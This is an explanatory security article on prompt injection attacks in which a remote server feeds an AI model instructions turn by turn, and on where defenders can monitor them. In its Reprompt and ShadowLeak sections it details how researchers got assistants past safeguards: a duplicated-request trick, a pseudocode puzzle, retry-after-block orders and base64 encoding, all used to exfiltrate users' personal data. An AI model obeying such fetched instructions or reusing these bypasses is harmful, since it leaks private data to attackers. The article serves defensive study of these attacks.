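# Detecting prompt injection when a remote server supplies the instructions turn by turn

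## How an AI assistant comes to obey a remote server

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or developer. In the simplest case, the attacker writes out everything the model should do and hides it in a web page or an email. In other attacks, the first prompt only tells the assistant to contact a web server and act on whatever it returns. The attacker's server then sends instructions on what to steal or do, one reply at a time. Security software on the user's device that scans the first prompt finds little more than an instruction to open a web address.

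The basic mechanism relies on an assistant that fetches pages, reads them and acts on what it reads, as vendors design assistants to do. It does not require a conventional software bug, such as a memory error.

### The agent loop

A language model on its own only takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a web page or send an email. Developers therefore wrap the model in a program that runs tools for it, such as a web search, a file reader or a command line. To use a tool, the model outputs a tool call, which is a short piece of structured text that names the tool and gives its inputs. The combination of model, program and tools is called an agent.

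*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs through. The program assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's message, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call. If it returns a tool call, the program runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model gives a final answer. In Bolin's example, a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The model first outputs a command to read the file, and the program runs it and appends the file's text to the prompt. The model's next prompt then contains both the user's request and the contents of the file.

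The whole prompt has to fit in the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can handle in one pass, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Each new prompt in Codex begins with the entire previous prompt, so a sentence that entered from a web page at the second step is still in the prompt at the twentieth, unless the program has compacted (shortened) the conversation.

Here, a turn is one cycle in which the model reads new input and either answers or calls a tool. The user doesn't have to take part. Bolin uses the word more broadly, for everything between a user's message and the assistant's reply, and notes that one such turn could include hundreds of tool calls.

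By late 2026, agents can work through long jobs while the user does something else. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) lists web browsers, code interpreters, file systems and payment services among the tools they use.

### Instructions and data in a single stream

The loop puts the user's request and a stranger's web page into the same prompt. This can be dangerous because the model has no reliable way to distinguish the two.

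In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with an older attack. In an SQL injection, an attacker types commands in SQL, a database query language, into an ordinary field on a web page, and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which ensure that the database engine never interprets user input as a command. Language models have no equivalent protection because they predict the next token from all the text so far, and at that level the developer's instruction and the contents of a fetched page are the same kind of input.

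In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) recalls coining "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, because both come from mixing trusted and untrusted content. David C considers the analogy dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to expect a complete fix. Their views are closer than this suggests, since Willison also writes that models cannot reliably weigh instructions by where they came from.

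Developers try to mark the difference between instructions and data. Codex assigns a role to each message in its prompt and ranks system messages above developer messages, and developer messages above user messages. Model makers train models to respect such rankings, and other techniques flag outside content as data. These measures make a model less likely to act on a planted instruction. David C, however, sees them as attempts to impose a distinction that the technology itself lacks, and thinks it sounder to assume that some risk will always remain.

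Fetched content should have the least authority over an agent. Chu describes the usual order of authority as developer, operator (the business that deploys the agent), user and finally environment, meaning whatever the agent reads from the outside world. But according to Chu, most agents treat material from the environment as highly trustworthy, and tool output typically re-enters the context with no explicit mark of how far to trust it. Chu's survey of 116 papers traces every attack on the tool layer to this inversion. Chu alone classified the papers, so I would treat "every" with some caution, but David C makes the same diagnosis.

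Prompt injection takes two forms. In direct prompt injection, someone types hostile text straight into the model's input box, and that person is often a user trying to get around a chatbot's restrictions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places the text in content that the model fetches or is shown, and may never interact with the assistant. In David C's example, a recruiter has a model score job applications. One candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to disregard its instructions and approve the application, and the model may comply.

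*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept of indirect prompt injection and showed why it deserved separate attention. Microsoft's Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a known jailbreak prompt (text meant to defeat a model's restrictions), but the model followed the same kind of text when it arrived through a web page. Microsoft had apparently filtered the user's input but not the fetched content.

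An attack that relies on a remote server can begin with indirect injection, where the first prompt sits in a web page, or with direct injection, where the attacker tricks the user into submitting it, for instance by slipping it into text that the user copies and pastes. The model fetches everything the server sends afterwards, so the instructions for the attack itself always arrive indirectly.

### Which machine makes the request

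The client is the user's device, browser or app. The AI provider is the company that runs the assistant and hosts the model in its data centres. The attacker's server is a remote machine that returns the instructions the assistant is meant to follow and receives stolen data.

An ordinary web fetch shows how traffic moves between such places. With the tool that Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* documents, the sequence runs as follows when a user asks for a summary of an article:

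1. The client sends the user's message, including the article's address, to the AI provider.
2. The model produces a tool call that contains the address.
3. The provider's system contacts the website and retrieves the text of the page.
4. The provider's system adds that text to the model's context.
5. The model writes a summary, and the provider returns it to the client.

The client never contacts the website. If the address belongs to an attacker, the steps are the same, and the hostile text goes from the attacker's server to the provider's data centre without first passing through the user's device.

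Website owners can see this arrangement from the server's side. OpenAI tells them that when a user asks ChatGPT a question, it may visit their pages under the name ChatGPT-User, and OpenAI publishes the IP addresses those visits come from. Google does the same for agents that it hosts and that browse and act at a user's request.

Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* divides tools by where their code runs. Server tools, including web search and web fetch, run on Anthropic's infrastructure. Client tools, such as a command line, run in the application that calls the model, which must send each result back before the model can continue. In the local version of Codex, the model runs remotely but the agent executes shell commands on the user's machine, so a command that downloads a page uses the user's own connection.

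For these attacks, the important case is when the provider runs the whole loop. Anthropic says its server tools run in a "server-side agentic loop", where the result of each call follows directly and the client has nothing to return. An assistant can therefore fetch a page, read it and fetch another without the client doing anything. Anthropic's interface includes the fetched text in its response to the calling application, so the client may receive a record, but only after the fetch has happened.

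As a safety rule, Anthropic's fetch tool rejects addresses that the model has made up. It accepts addresses from the user's messages and from earlier search or fetch results, so a page can supply the next address to visit. This lets the assistant follow ordinary links, but it also lets an attacker lead the assistant from one reply to the next.

### Fixed payloads and server-chosen payloads

Security researchers call the harmful part of an attack its payload. In the CV example, the payload is fixed. The candidate wrote all of it before the recruiter opened the file, and anyone who reads the whole file will find it. A server-chosen payload is assembled during the attack. The attacker's server sends one instruction, receives the assistant's answer and uses that answer to select the next instruction.

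Greshake and colleagues demonstrated two intermediate cases in 2023. The first, which they called a multi-stage exploit, used a mock search application. When a user asked about Albert Einstein, the model retrieved a Wikipedia page containing a short hidden comment with an instruction to search for a particular keyword. That search returned a second text, controlled by the attacker, which could be as long and blatant as the attacker liked because the user would never see it. Splitting the attack hid the payload from anyone who inspected only the Wikipedia page, but the researchers had written both texts in advance, so a scanner that also ran the keyword search could have read all of it.

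The other demonstration started with a model that an earlier injection had already compromised. Before answering each user request, the model fetched new instructions from a mock attacker's server. The instruction in the test was harmless and made the assistant talk like a pirate. But the attacker could change the text on the server at any time, and the researchers noted that the link might carry messages in both directions. They called this command and control, the term used in conventional malware for a channel through which an attacker keeps sending new instructions to a compromised system. Fetching instructions regularly would give the attacker a lasting back door into the model.

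Neither experiment used a live service. The tools in the mock applications returned prepared content and could not reach real websites, and the team did not try the multi-stage exploit on Bing Chat because that would have meant planting an injection on the public web. They measured no success rates, though they remarked that their prompts often worked on the first attempt. Later that year, Greshake, Endres and colleagues wrote in *Compromising LLMs*, their slides for the Black Hat security conference, that all their attacks had worked as predicted on systems such as Bing. They also asked whether remote control might lead to botnets of language models. For these two demonstrations, however, the paper reports only the mock versions. The experiments established that a model would fetch its instructions from elsewhere, which was in doubt at the time.

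Attacks such as Varonis' *Reprompt* added a server that adapts, basing its follow-up instructions to Microsoft Copilot on the assistant's earlier responses. An adaptive server can send different instructions to different victims, and can wait to ask for something sensitive until an innocuous answer shows that the victim is worth targeting. Defenders therefore cannot recover the later instructions by examining the first prompt, as they might with a fixed payload, because the server has not yet chosen them.

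The server's instructions don't need to be detailed. In one Bing Chat test, Greshake and colleagues told the model to get the user's real name without raising suspicion, but gave it no script. The model chatted about the user's plans and job, learned that the user was a journalist, and then asked whether they wrote under a pen name. If the model can work out the details itself, the server can keep each reply short and bland, which gives a filter less evidence of an attack.

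### Two meanings of "multi-turn"

In AI security, "multi-turn attack" refers to two different situations. In one, a user starts with an innocent question and moves a little closer to a forbidden subject with each message, hoping that the model will have accepted too much to refuse. The user is the adversary and sends every step of the escalation through the input box.

In remote-server attacks, the turns pass between the assistant and the server. The user is the victim and may contribute only a single message or click. Any escalation happens in the server's replies and the assistant's next requests. Because the assistant may fetch many pages before it responds to the user, the entire attack could take place within one turn of the conversation, in Bolin's broader sense of "turn".

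A safeguard designed for conversations with several user messages can miss an attack in which the user sends one message and a remote server supplies the later instructions. For example, a monitor that compares a user's later messages with the first has nothing to compare if the user sends only one.

### What data theft requires

An assistant that obeys a stranger is not yet an assistant that leaks. Willison named three conditions which together let an attacker steal data, and called the combination the "lethal trifecta":

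- The agent has access to private data.
- It takes in untrusted content, that is, text or images that an attacker could control.
- It can communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out. Security specialists call the sending of private data to someone not entitled to it exfiltration.

The conditions are easier to meet than they look. An agent with access to a mailbox has private data in it, and anyone can add untrusted content by sending an email. Willison also cites an official tool that connected agents to GitHub, the code-hosting service. That tool met all three conditions by itself because it could read public comments from strangers, open private code and publish material where outsiders could see it.

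Web fetching can meet two of the conditions at once. A fetch brings in whatever the server returns, and it can also send data out in the address it requests. Greshake and colleagues noted in 2023 that an attacker could misuse such read operations to transmit information. If an assistant puts a user's name in the address of the next page it requests, the server receives the name and returns a further instruction in the same exchange. The remaining condition is access to private data, and a personal assistant usually has some in its chat history or its memory of the user. Anthropic's rule against made-up addresses is meant to restrict this channel, though the company warns that some risk remains.

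Willison's conditions apply only to data theft. An injected instruction to delete files or give a false summary can do damage without an outgoing channel. The exchange with a server still matters most for theft, because each piece of stolen data can help the attacker decide what to ask for next.

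## The Reprompt attack on Microsoft Copilot, step by step

In January 2026, the security company Varonis disclosed Reprompt, its name for an attack on Microsoft Copilot that needed a single click. The victim opened a link to Microsoft's own website, Copilot ran a prompt contained in that link, and the attacker's server then collected personal details from the assistant one web request at a time. The attack worked against Copilot Personal. TechRepublic reports in *How ‘Reprompt’ Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) that Microsoft ties this version to consumer accounts and builds it into Windows and the Edge browser.

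Varonis published both the attacker's prompt and the server's replies, so readers can follow the exchange turn by turn. The attack combines a link that fills in a prompt, an instruction to do everything twice, and a chain of server replies, each specifying the next item to send. The victim didn't have to type anything, install a plugin or connect Copilot to another service. Varonis contrasts this with EchoLeak, an earlier attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for organisations.

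Nearly everything public about Reprompt comes from Varonis, which sells data security products and offers a demonstration of them at the end of its report. News outlets repeated the company's findings without independently testing the attack. Varonis doesn't give a success rate or the number of trials, so its report shows that the attack worked but not how reliably.

### A link that fills in the prompt

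A web address can carry extra information after a question mark, in named fields called parameters. Copilot accepted prompts through a parameter named "q", so opening its address with "q" set to "Hello" had the same effect as typing the word and pressing Enter. Many AI services offer such links because they save typing and help with automation. Varonis credits earlier research on the parameter by Tenable for ChatGPT and by LayerX for Perplexity.

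An attacker can put a much longer text in the same field and send the link by email or chat. The link leads to Microsoft's real site, so checking the domain name, a standard precaution against phishing, gives no protection. Dor Yardeni, Varonis' director of security research, warned in The Hacker News (2026) against links that open AI assistants and come from unknown sources, even on a legitimate domain. The page loads in a browser where the victim is already signed in, so the attacker needs no password and the prompt runs with Copilot's existing access, including access to its memory of past conversations.

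Reprompt begins as a direct injection and becomes an indirect one when the server first answers. The link delivers the attacker's first prompt to Copilot in the place reserved for the user's own words, so even a model that perfectly separated user instructions from web content would take it for the user's. The Hacker News attributes Reprompt to AI systems' inability to tell a user's instructions from those in fetched data, but that explanation applies only to the server's replies.

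Varonis' later report, *CoSnitch* (2026), describes another one-click attack on Copilot Personal, which the company reported to Microsoft in December 2025. In that attack, the "q" parameter alone only filled in the text box, and the user would still have had to press Enter. A second, undocumented parameter made the prompt run. The researchers learned of it by repeatedly asking Copilot why a prompt could not run automatically. In one answer, Copilot named the parameter and said that Microsoft had disabled it, but it still worked. Varonis doesn't reconcile this with its January report, in which "q" alone was enough. Microsoft may have changed the behaviour between the two discoveries, but that is a guess. In both accounts, a link could run a prompt that the user had not written or read.

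### Doing everything twice

To steal data, the prompt had to make Copilot put private information into a web address and then fetch that address. As safeguards, Copilot usually would not fetch an address without a valid reason, and it might also review the request and alter any sensitive data in it. Varonis' first attempt, a plain request to insert the username into an address and open it, failed.

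The researchers presented the request as a puzzle to give Copilot a reason to comply. They defined a few variables in pseudocode, an informal notation that resembles a computer program, and one variable stood for the user's name. They asked Copilot to combine the variables into a web address and identify a bird, pleaded for help, and reminded it to get the variables right first. The address pointed to the attacker's server, so opening it would send the user's name there.

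To get around the other safeguard, they told Copilot to check its own work by making every call twice, comparing the results and showing only the better one. They tested this with a made-up marker phrase in place of real personal data. Copilot removed the phrase from the address on the first request but sent it intact on the second.

Varonis concluded that the safeguard covered only the initial web request, and supposed that Microsoft had limited it for performance reasons. The test supports the conclusion about coverage but doesn't prove it, because the researchers could observe Copilot only from outside and describe a single pair of requests. If the safeguard used a language model to judge requests, it could have caught the phrase once and missed it the next time by chance. Repeating the test many times would distinguish between these explanations.

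Under either explanation, repetition helps the attacker. The attacker needs only one request to get through, and their prompt determines how many Copilot makes. If the check covers only the first request, the second leaks the data every time. If the check covers every request but sometimes misses, each repeat gives the attacker another chance to get the data out. For example, a filter that catches 90% of independent attempts would let at least one of ten through about 65% of the time.

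Removing the phrase from one outgoing address also left it in Copilot's context, where the second tool call could use it. Such a safeguard therefore has to check every outgoing request, and it would work better if it also treated a blocked request as a reason to suspect the next one.

### The chain of server replies

Up to this point, one link could extract one item, and Varonis notes that a user could easily identify what the attacker was taking. The researchers therefore added a few instructions to the bird puzzle. If no picture of a bird appeared, Copilot was to continue from whatever came back, follow the instructions in the address, start again if anything blocked it, and keep going. These additions replaced the instruction to do everything twice, but retrying after a block could have much the same effect.

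The server returned a short message instead of a picture. It congratulated Copilot on reaching the first stage and gave the next address, with a blank for Copilot to fill in with the user's time. When Copilot fetched that address, the server received the time and replied with another address that had a new blank. The table goes through the exchange that Varonis published.

| Turn | What the attacker asks for | What the server learns | What a reader of the original link could have known |
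|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The username, requested in the link itself | The user's name on the account | The server's address, the request for the username and the order to follow later replies |
| 2 | The user's time | The local time, a clue to the time zone | That more instructions might come, but not that they would ask for the time |
| 3 | The user's location, as city and country | Roughly where the user is | Nothing about a request for location |
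| 4 | Everything Copilot has learned about the user | Whatever personal details Copilot holds | Nothing about a request for personal details |
| 5 | A summary of the user's last conversation | What the user last discussed with Copilot | Nothing about a request for past conversations |

Some of the server's instructions dealt with practical problems. In turn 4, it told Copilot to write in capitals without spaces, which suits text that has to fit inside a web address. In turns 4 and 5, it specified the actual user, not a character in the story. Varonis doesn't explain this remark, but Copilot may have treated the exchange as fiction and invented a person.

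The printed replies would work equally well as a fixed script, since none depends on an earlier answer. Varonis says the server could also adapt, for example by probing for more sensitive details once it detected that the victim worked in a certain industry.

The attacker can reach only what Copilot can reach, and each request holds only as much text as fits in a web address, so a large theft would take many turns. Varonis's claim that there is no limit to the amount or type of data an attacker could take is therefore too strong. Varonis lists examples of questions an attacker could ask, such as where the user lives, what holidays the user has planned and which files the user opened that day. The printed exchange covers only the items in the table.

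The pattern resembles the command and control that Greshake and colleagues demonstrated in 2023 with a mock server. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a survey of how prompt injections developed into multistep malware, cites Reprompt.

### Why closing the tab did not stop the attack

According to Varonis, the theft began as soon as the victim clicked the link and continued even if the victim then closed the Copilot tab. Varonis says this was because the attack used the victim's signed-in session, which stayed valid after the chat closed. That explains why Copilot was still allowed to read the victim's data, but not what kept the exchange going, since a valid session does nothing by itself.

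The chain continued after the user closed the browser tab. If the tab had been fetching the attacker's pages, closing it would have ended the chain, so the agent loop was almost certainly running on Microsoft's computers, and the tab only submitted the prompt and displayed the answer. The *CoSnitch* findings support this. Varonis reports that an injected prompt ran to completion, including web fetches and chains of several turns, even when the user closed the tab immediately after the page loaded.

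Varonis shows that the Reprompt exchange could continue after the user closed the tab, but does not report how long it lasted or whether signing out would have stopped it. TechRepublic's description of Reprompt as a conversation that never ends therefore goes further than the evidence. Varonis advises users who notice unusual behaviour to close the session and report it. If that means closing the tab, by Varonis's own account it would be too late to stop the exchange.

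### Affected products and Microsoft's response

Varonis reported the flaw to Microsoft in August 2025, and Microsoft had patched it by 13 January 2026, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot vulnerability allowed attackers to quietly steal your personal data* (2026). SecurityWeek's *New ‘Reprompt’ Attack Silently Siphons Microsoft Copilot Data* quotes a Microsoft spokesperson, who thanked Varonis and said the company had rolled out protections against the scenario described and was working on further measures against similar techniques. This statement is the best confirmation from outside Varonis that the flaw was real, but it doesn't describe the protections. Microsoft may have extended the check to every request, changed how links run prompts, or done something else.

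It is also unclear whether users had to do anything to get the fix. Malwarebytes, in *“Reprompt” attack lets attackers steal data from Microsoft Copilot* (2026), tells readers to install Microsoft's January updates. But the weaknesses Varonis describes appear to be in the Copilot service, which Microsoft can change on its own servers, and Varonis says only that Microsoft had confirmed the patch.

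Microsoft does not appear to have published a security advisory for Reprompt or given it a CVE number, the industry's standard identifier for known flaws. The Microsoft Security Response Center did publish an advisory that fits CoSnitch, *CVE-2026-24301 Microsoft Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, on 18 August 2026, the day Varonis says Microsoft shipped the CoSnitch patches. The advisory rates the flaw critical, records no exploitation and requires no action from users. It credits a Varonis researcher and two other people, one of them at Microsoft, so Varonis was apparently not alone in finding problems of this kind in Copilot.

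The January patch for Reprompt did not stop CoSnitch, another attack that sent data out through the same channel, an address that Copilot fetched. Microsoft received the CoSnitch report the month before that patch and took about eight months to fix the flaw. In one CoSnitch test, Copilot retrieved an email containing a plaintext password from a connected Gmail account.

On 15 January 2026, Malwarebytes reported no evidence that anyone had used Reprompt in a real attack. This is only mildly reassuring, because the malicious requests would have resembled Copilot's ordinary page fetches. Microsoft is best placed to look for them in its logs, but it did not mention in its statement to SecurityWeek whether it had looked.

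Varonis says that Reprompt did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot. Malwarebytes recommends that version for work data because it has audit records, administrator-set restrictions, and data loss prevention rules, which can block, log or warn about attempts to send items such as card numbers. Copilot Personal lacked these controls in Varonis' research. Neither company shows that these controls protected Microsoft 365 Copilot from Reprompt.

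Other attacks did reach the business version. Varonis disclosed SearchLeak in June 2026, and *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) described another attack in August. In Lahav's attack, a user asks Copilot about a malicious document, which opens a channel for the attacker to send prompts, read the replies and decide what to ask next. Lahav calls it the first documented case of "remote prompt execution", defined as adaptive, two-way control of an assistant after a single trigger. Reprompt, as Varonis described it seven months earlier, seems to meet that definition too.

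### Varonis' advice to vendors

Varonis recommends that vendors treat all external input, including links and pre-filled prompts, as untrusted and keep applying checks throughout a task. For the "q" parameter, the simplest measure would be to fill in the text box and wait for the user to press Enter. This would protect only users who read the prompt before pressing Enter. Varonis advises users to read pre-filled prompts, but that doesn't help when a prompt runs as soon as the page loads, as it did in Reprompt.

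The company also wants safeguards to persist across repeated actions, follow-up requests and regenerated outputs. This is its most specific recommendation, and it directly addresses the double request. But a safeguard that recognises private data only by its appearance would still miss data that doesn't look secret, such as a city name. In *CoSnitch*, the researchers also converted stolen text to base64, which encodes it as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Varonis says this helps to avoid filters looking for passwords or keys.

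Varonis also advises vendors to plan for an assistant that can do as much damage as a malicious insider. They should give it the least access it needs, keep audit records and watch for abnormal behaviour. These measures could reduce what an attacker gains from an injection and help someone notice it, but they would not stop it. Varonis reports no tests of any of these recommendations.

All of this advice concerns the vendor's own systems, and Varonis has little confidence in checks on the user's device. It says client-side monitoring tools "won't catch these malicious prompts" because the leak happens during the back-and-forth with the server, not through anything obvious in the user's prompt. In the same report, Varonis says more cautiously that the chain makes detection "extremely difficult", and more absolutely that client-side tools "can't detect data exfiltration" because every command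 after the initial prompt comes from the server.

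## What each monitoring point can and cannot see

Client-side tools can detect the theft in some cases, depending on which computer runs the agent, although Varonis says they can't. When the agent runs on the provider's servers, as Copilot does, the attacker's replies and the stolen data don't pass through the user's device. A coding agent that runs commands on a laptop can fetch the replies and send the data from that laptop, so a monitor there can record both.

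### Five places to watch

A defender can look for the first prompt, the reply from the attacker's server, the tool call that requests the next page, and the outgoing data. The table shows what five monitoring points can read when the provider runs the agent.

| Monitoring point | First prompt | Fetched reply | Tool call | Outgoing data | What limits the view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser or device | Yes, if the user submits it | Only if the provider returns a copy | Only if the provider reports it | At most in an address the provider reports | The provider makes the requests |
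| Company network, without decryption | No | No | No | No | Encryption, and the provider makes the requests |
| Company gateway in front of the AI service | Yes, if the user submits it and the gateway can decrypt it | Only if the provider returns a copy | Only if the provider reports it | At most in an address the provider reports | The provider makes the requests |
| AI provider | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Encoding can disguise the data |
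| Destination server | Only if its owner wrote the prompt | Yes | Only the resulting web request | Yes | The attacker usually controls it |

Web traffic is normally encrypted with TLS, the encryption behind "https" addresses. A network monitor that doesn't decrypt it can record that a laptop contacted ChatGPT and roughly how much data moved, but not the text of the prompt. It also records no connection to the attacker's server, because nothing on the company's network connects to that server.

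Companies can get around the encryption with TLS inspection, in which a gateway decrypts traffic, reads it and encrypts it again. Microsoft offers a gateway feature called Prompt Shield that scans prompts sent to Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude and other services and blocks those that look like attacks. It requires TLS inspection and a client program on the company's Windows devices. The feature, still in preview, checks text but not files, and it truncates prompts longer than 10,000 characters. If it truncates only the copy it scans, an attacker could put the instruction to contact a server in the part that isn't scanned.

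Gateways can read more when the agent's own traffic passes through them. Another Microsoft preview feature, Generative AI Insights, logs prompts and traffic in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. For each MCP operation, it stores the request and the response, up to 65 KB per event. If an agent on a company laptop consults a remote MCP server, the log can contain the server's reply. The log can't cover MCP servers running on the laptop, because their traffic never crosses the network.

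The same product can log MCP traffic from agents built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's agent-building service, because Microsoft can route that traffic through the customer's monitor. Providers could in principle give customers similar access to their agents' web requests, although in this case Microsoft makes both the agents and the monitor.

Otherwise, the customer has to rely on the provider's records, which vary. Anthropic's fetch tool includes the fetched page in its response. If the application receives that response as a stream, the address arrives first, then the page after a pause for the fetch. A gateway reading the stream might detect a user's name in the address, but cutting off the stream then may not stop the request.

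OpenAI's web search tool reports the searches it ran and the pages it opened, and can list every address the model consulted. Its documented output for text searches doesn't include the contents of those pages. A company could therefore learn that the model had visited an unfamiliar server without learning what instructions the server had sent. For long jobs in background mode, the application may collect the result well after the data has leaked. These records are for developers who build on the models, and an ordinary chat window may show less.

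The AI provider can read all four things, so it is best placed to monitor this kind of assistant. The destination server holds a full record of the requests and replies, but its owner is usually the attacker. If the attack passes through a legitimate hosting service instead, the service's operator might be able to help investigators.

### Why scoring the first prompt is not enough

A session consists of the first prompt and the replies that the server sends later. The same first prompt can start a hostile or a harmless session, depending on those replies.

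A first-prompt detector calculates a score f(p) and raises an alert if the score reaches a threshold t. Since r plays no part in f(p), every session that starts with p gets the same score. The detector flags all of these sessions or none of them, so for any given p:

P(alert | hostile, p) = P(alert | harmless, p)

The left side is the detection rate, and the right side is the false positive rate. Both are 1 if f(p) ≥ t and 0 otherwise. Some detectors are partly random, such as a language model whose output varies for the same prompt. If such a detector flags 30% of sessions, it flags, on average, 30% of the hostile ones and 30% of the harmless ones. A better model or a different threshold can change the percentage, but it will still be the same for both groups.

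For example, suppose 1,000 sessions start with the same request to open and follow a setup guide at a certain address. In 990 of them, the server returns the real guide. In the other 10, an attacker has taken over the server and returns instructions to steal data.

| Detector | Hostile sessions flagged, out of 10 | Harmless sessions flagged, out of 990 | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
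| Flags this prompt | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| Doesn't flag this prompt | 0 | 0 | No alerts |
| Flags 30% of sessions at random | 3 | 297 | 1% |
| Reads the replies, with an assumed 90% detection rate and 2% false positive rate | 9 | About 20 | About 31% |

The argument applies only to sessions with the same first prompt. Suppose the company also records 9,000 harmless sessions with ordinary requests. A detector that flags only the setup prompt catches every attack with a false positive rate of 990 in 9,990, or about 10%, which is much better than chance. But 99% of its alerts are still wrong, and no detector that checks only the first prompt can do better on this one. The value of scanning first prompts therefore depends on how often honest users write prompts that look like an attacker's.

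### Delegation as a warning sign

A monitor reading the first prompt in Reprompt could have seen that it put an unknown server in charge, because it told the assistant to do whatever an address returned and to start again if blocked. Varonis is right, though, that the prompt didn't reveal everything the attacker would take.

Telling a model to fetch text from an outside address and obey it is a form of delegation. Asking it to summarise a page is different because the model is meant to treat the page as information. A detector could look for this difference without knowing anything about the server.

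However, honest users also tell agents to follow remote instructions. Mintlify, a company that hosts software documentation, recommends installing an add-on for Codex by telling the agent to fetch and follow instructions from an address on GitHub. That request is very close to the core of an attacker's first prompt. Ryaboy's *install.md* proposed a standard format for installation guides written for models to carry out, and gave a command that downloads such a guide and passes it straight to Claude. Mintlify dropped the format in January 2026 in favour of skill.md, which covers using the software as well as installing it.

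Even a rare kind of legitimate request can produce many false alarms. Mintlify, where Ryaboy works, logged over 213 million agent requests to its customers' documentation in July 2026. If one in a thousand came from a prompt that delegated in this way, a rule against delegation would have raised about 213,000 alerts that month.

Some services ask for ongoing delegation. Willison quotes the setup instructions for Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, which tell the agent to fetch a file from the site every four hours or more and follow it. He points out that the owner could change the file or an intruder could take over the site. In either case, the session would turn from harmless to hostile while the prompt stayed the same, as in the numerical example. ClawHub, a site that distributes instruction packages for agents, flagged a Moltbook package for telling agents to follow remote documents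 but also described it as plausibly a normal client for a social network, and both judgements seem reasonable.

Ryaboy answers the security objection by saying that people can read a guide before an agent runs it and can approve each step. He also argues that malicious intent is harder to hide in plain language than in a script, and tells users to stick to sources they trust. Tests by Kao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *You Told Me to Do It*, cast doubt on human review. They planted data-stealing instructions in README files, the introductory documents of software projects, using 500 real files for their benchmark. A commercial agent sent out private data in up to 85% of trials. None of the 15 people in their user study noticed the planted instructions.

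Kao and colleagues also tried 12 rule-based defences and six that used language models, but neither kind could detect the instructions reliably without too many false positives. These attacks used fixed text, which a careful reader could have inspected in advance. If the server chooses the payload, the harmful text may not exist yet when the user reviews the guide.

Users also cannot rely on the agent to check what it is about to run. In one task in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), Claude Opus read a README carefully and then ran the setup script without opening it. Neither of the two models tested inspected the script in any trial.

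Other features of the first prompt can help distinguish an attack from an installation. A setup guide has little reason to put the user's name in a web address, or to tell an agent to keep going after a security check blocks it. An attacker who knows that a detector checks for these features can leave them out of the first prompt and have the server supply them later. The instruction to follow the server is harder to leave out, though the attacker can word it as politely as an honest guide would. That instruction is therefore a better reason to examine the rest of the session closely than to block the prompt.

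Software on the device has the advantage that it could detect when the user has not typed a prompt. In Reprompt, the prompt arrived inside a link. A browser extension could recognise this and hold a delegating prompt until the user confirmed it. This would help only with prompts that enter through the browser.

### ShadowLeak and data that leaves from the provider

On 18 September 2025, Radware (2025), a security company, announced an attack called ShadowLeak on Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that spends several minutes gathering material and writing a report. Radware's *ShadowLeak* sets out the steps:

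1. The attacker sends the victim an email that looks like routine correspondence about a company restructuring. Its instructions to the agent can be in tiny or white text.
2. The victim, who has connected Gmail to ChatGPT, asks Deep Research to go through the day's emails for information about a new employee process.
3. The agent reads the attacker's email and a genuine one from human resources, and copies an employee's name and home address from the genuine one.
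4. The agent opens a web address on the attacker's server with those details in it.

The victim's request was honest and didn't delegate anything to an outside address, so a scan of typed prompts would have found nothing. The hostile instructions were in an email, which OpenAI's systems read through the Gmail connection. The stolen data left from OpenAI's cloud. Radware says web gateways, device monitoring and browser policies can't detect or intercept such a leak. Radware doesn't report testing any of these products, and it sells security products, but its conclusion follows from the route the data took.

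Attacks before ShadowLeak were easier to observe from the user's device. In EchoLeak and AgentFlayer, the assistant's answer contained content such as an image from an attacker's address. When the user's browser displayed the answer, it requested the image, and that request carried the data out. A monitor on the device could have recorded the request. In ShadowLeak, the browser made no such request.

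ShadowLeak also shows why a provider can miss an attack that it has full access to. The agent refused the researchers' first, direct instructions to send personal data to an outside address. Naming the browsing tool and telling the agent to retry after failures worked some of the time, but the agent still wouldn't put raw personal details in the address. The researchers then told it to convert the details to base64 first, calling this a security measure. Radware reports that this worked in 100% of repeated tests, but doesn't say how many it ran. According to the company, the part of the system that makes web requests received only a harmless-looking string, because the model had already encoded the data.

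The ShadowLeak email contained all of the attacker's instructions, so the attack didn't test a server that chooses each reply as it goes. It is still evidence that data can leave without passing through the user's device. Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI had fixed it by early August.

Later attacks sent data out by the same route. OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from adding data to web addresses, but *ZombieAgent* describes how Radware researchers got around the restriction by giving ChatGPT a list of ready-made addresses, which it opened in an order that spelled out the data. OpenAI fixed that flaw on 16 December 2025.

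Claude's fetch tool had a similar weakness. Willison (2026) describes how Ayush Paul got Claude to reveal a user's name, home city and employer by having it follow a series of links on a hostile site. The site showed the attack only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude's fetcher, so an employee who opened the address to check it would have seen a different page. Anthropic's earlier rule let the tool follow links it found in fetched pages, so one server reply could lead Claude to the next. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following those links.

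### Agents that run on the user's machine

Client-side monitoring is much more useful when the agent runs on the device. To open a file, start another program or connect to a server, a program has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel (the core of the operating system). A monitor in the kernel can observe these calls regardless of how the attacker words the instructions or which server supplies them.

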